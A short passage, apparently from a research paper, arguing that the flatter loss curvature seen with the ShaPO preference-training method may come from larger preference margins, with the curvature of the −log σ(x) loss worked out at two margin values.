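The lower curvature may also reflect larger margins. Preference training typically uses the loss −log σ(x), where x is the margin between the preferred and rejected reply and σ here is the logistic function. The curvature of this loss with respect to x is σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)), which falls from about 0.20 at x = 1 to about 0.0025 at x = 6. Any method that enlarges the margins therefore tends to flatten the loss as well. Margins grew most during training with ShaPO, so its models may be safer because they have a stronger preference for safe replies, and not because the training widened the region in any other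 way.
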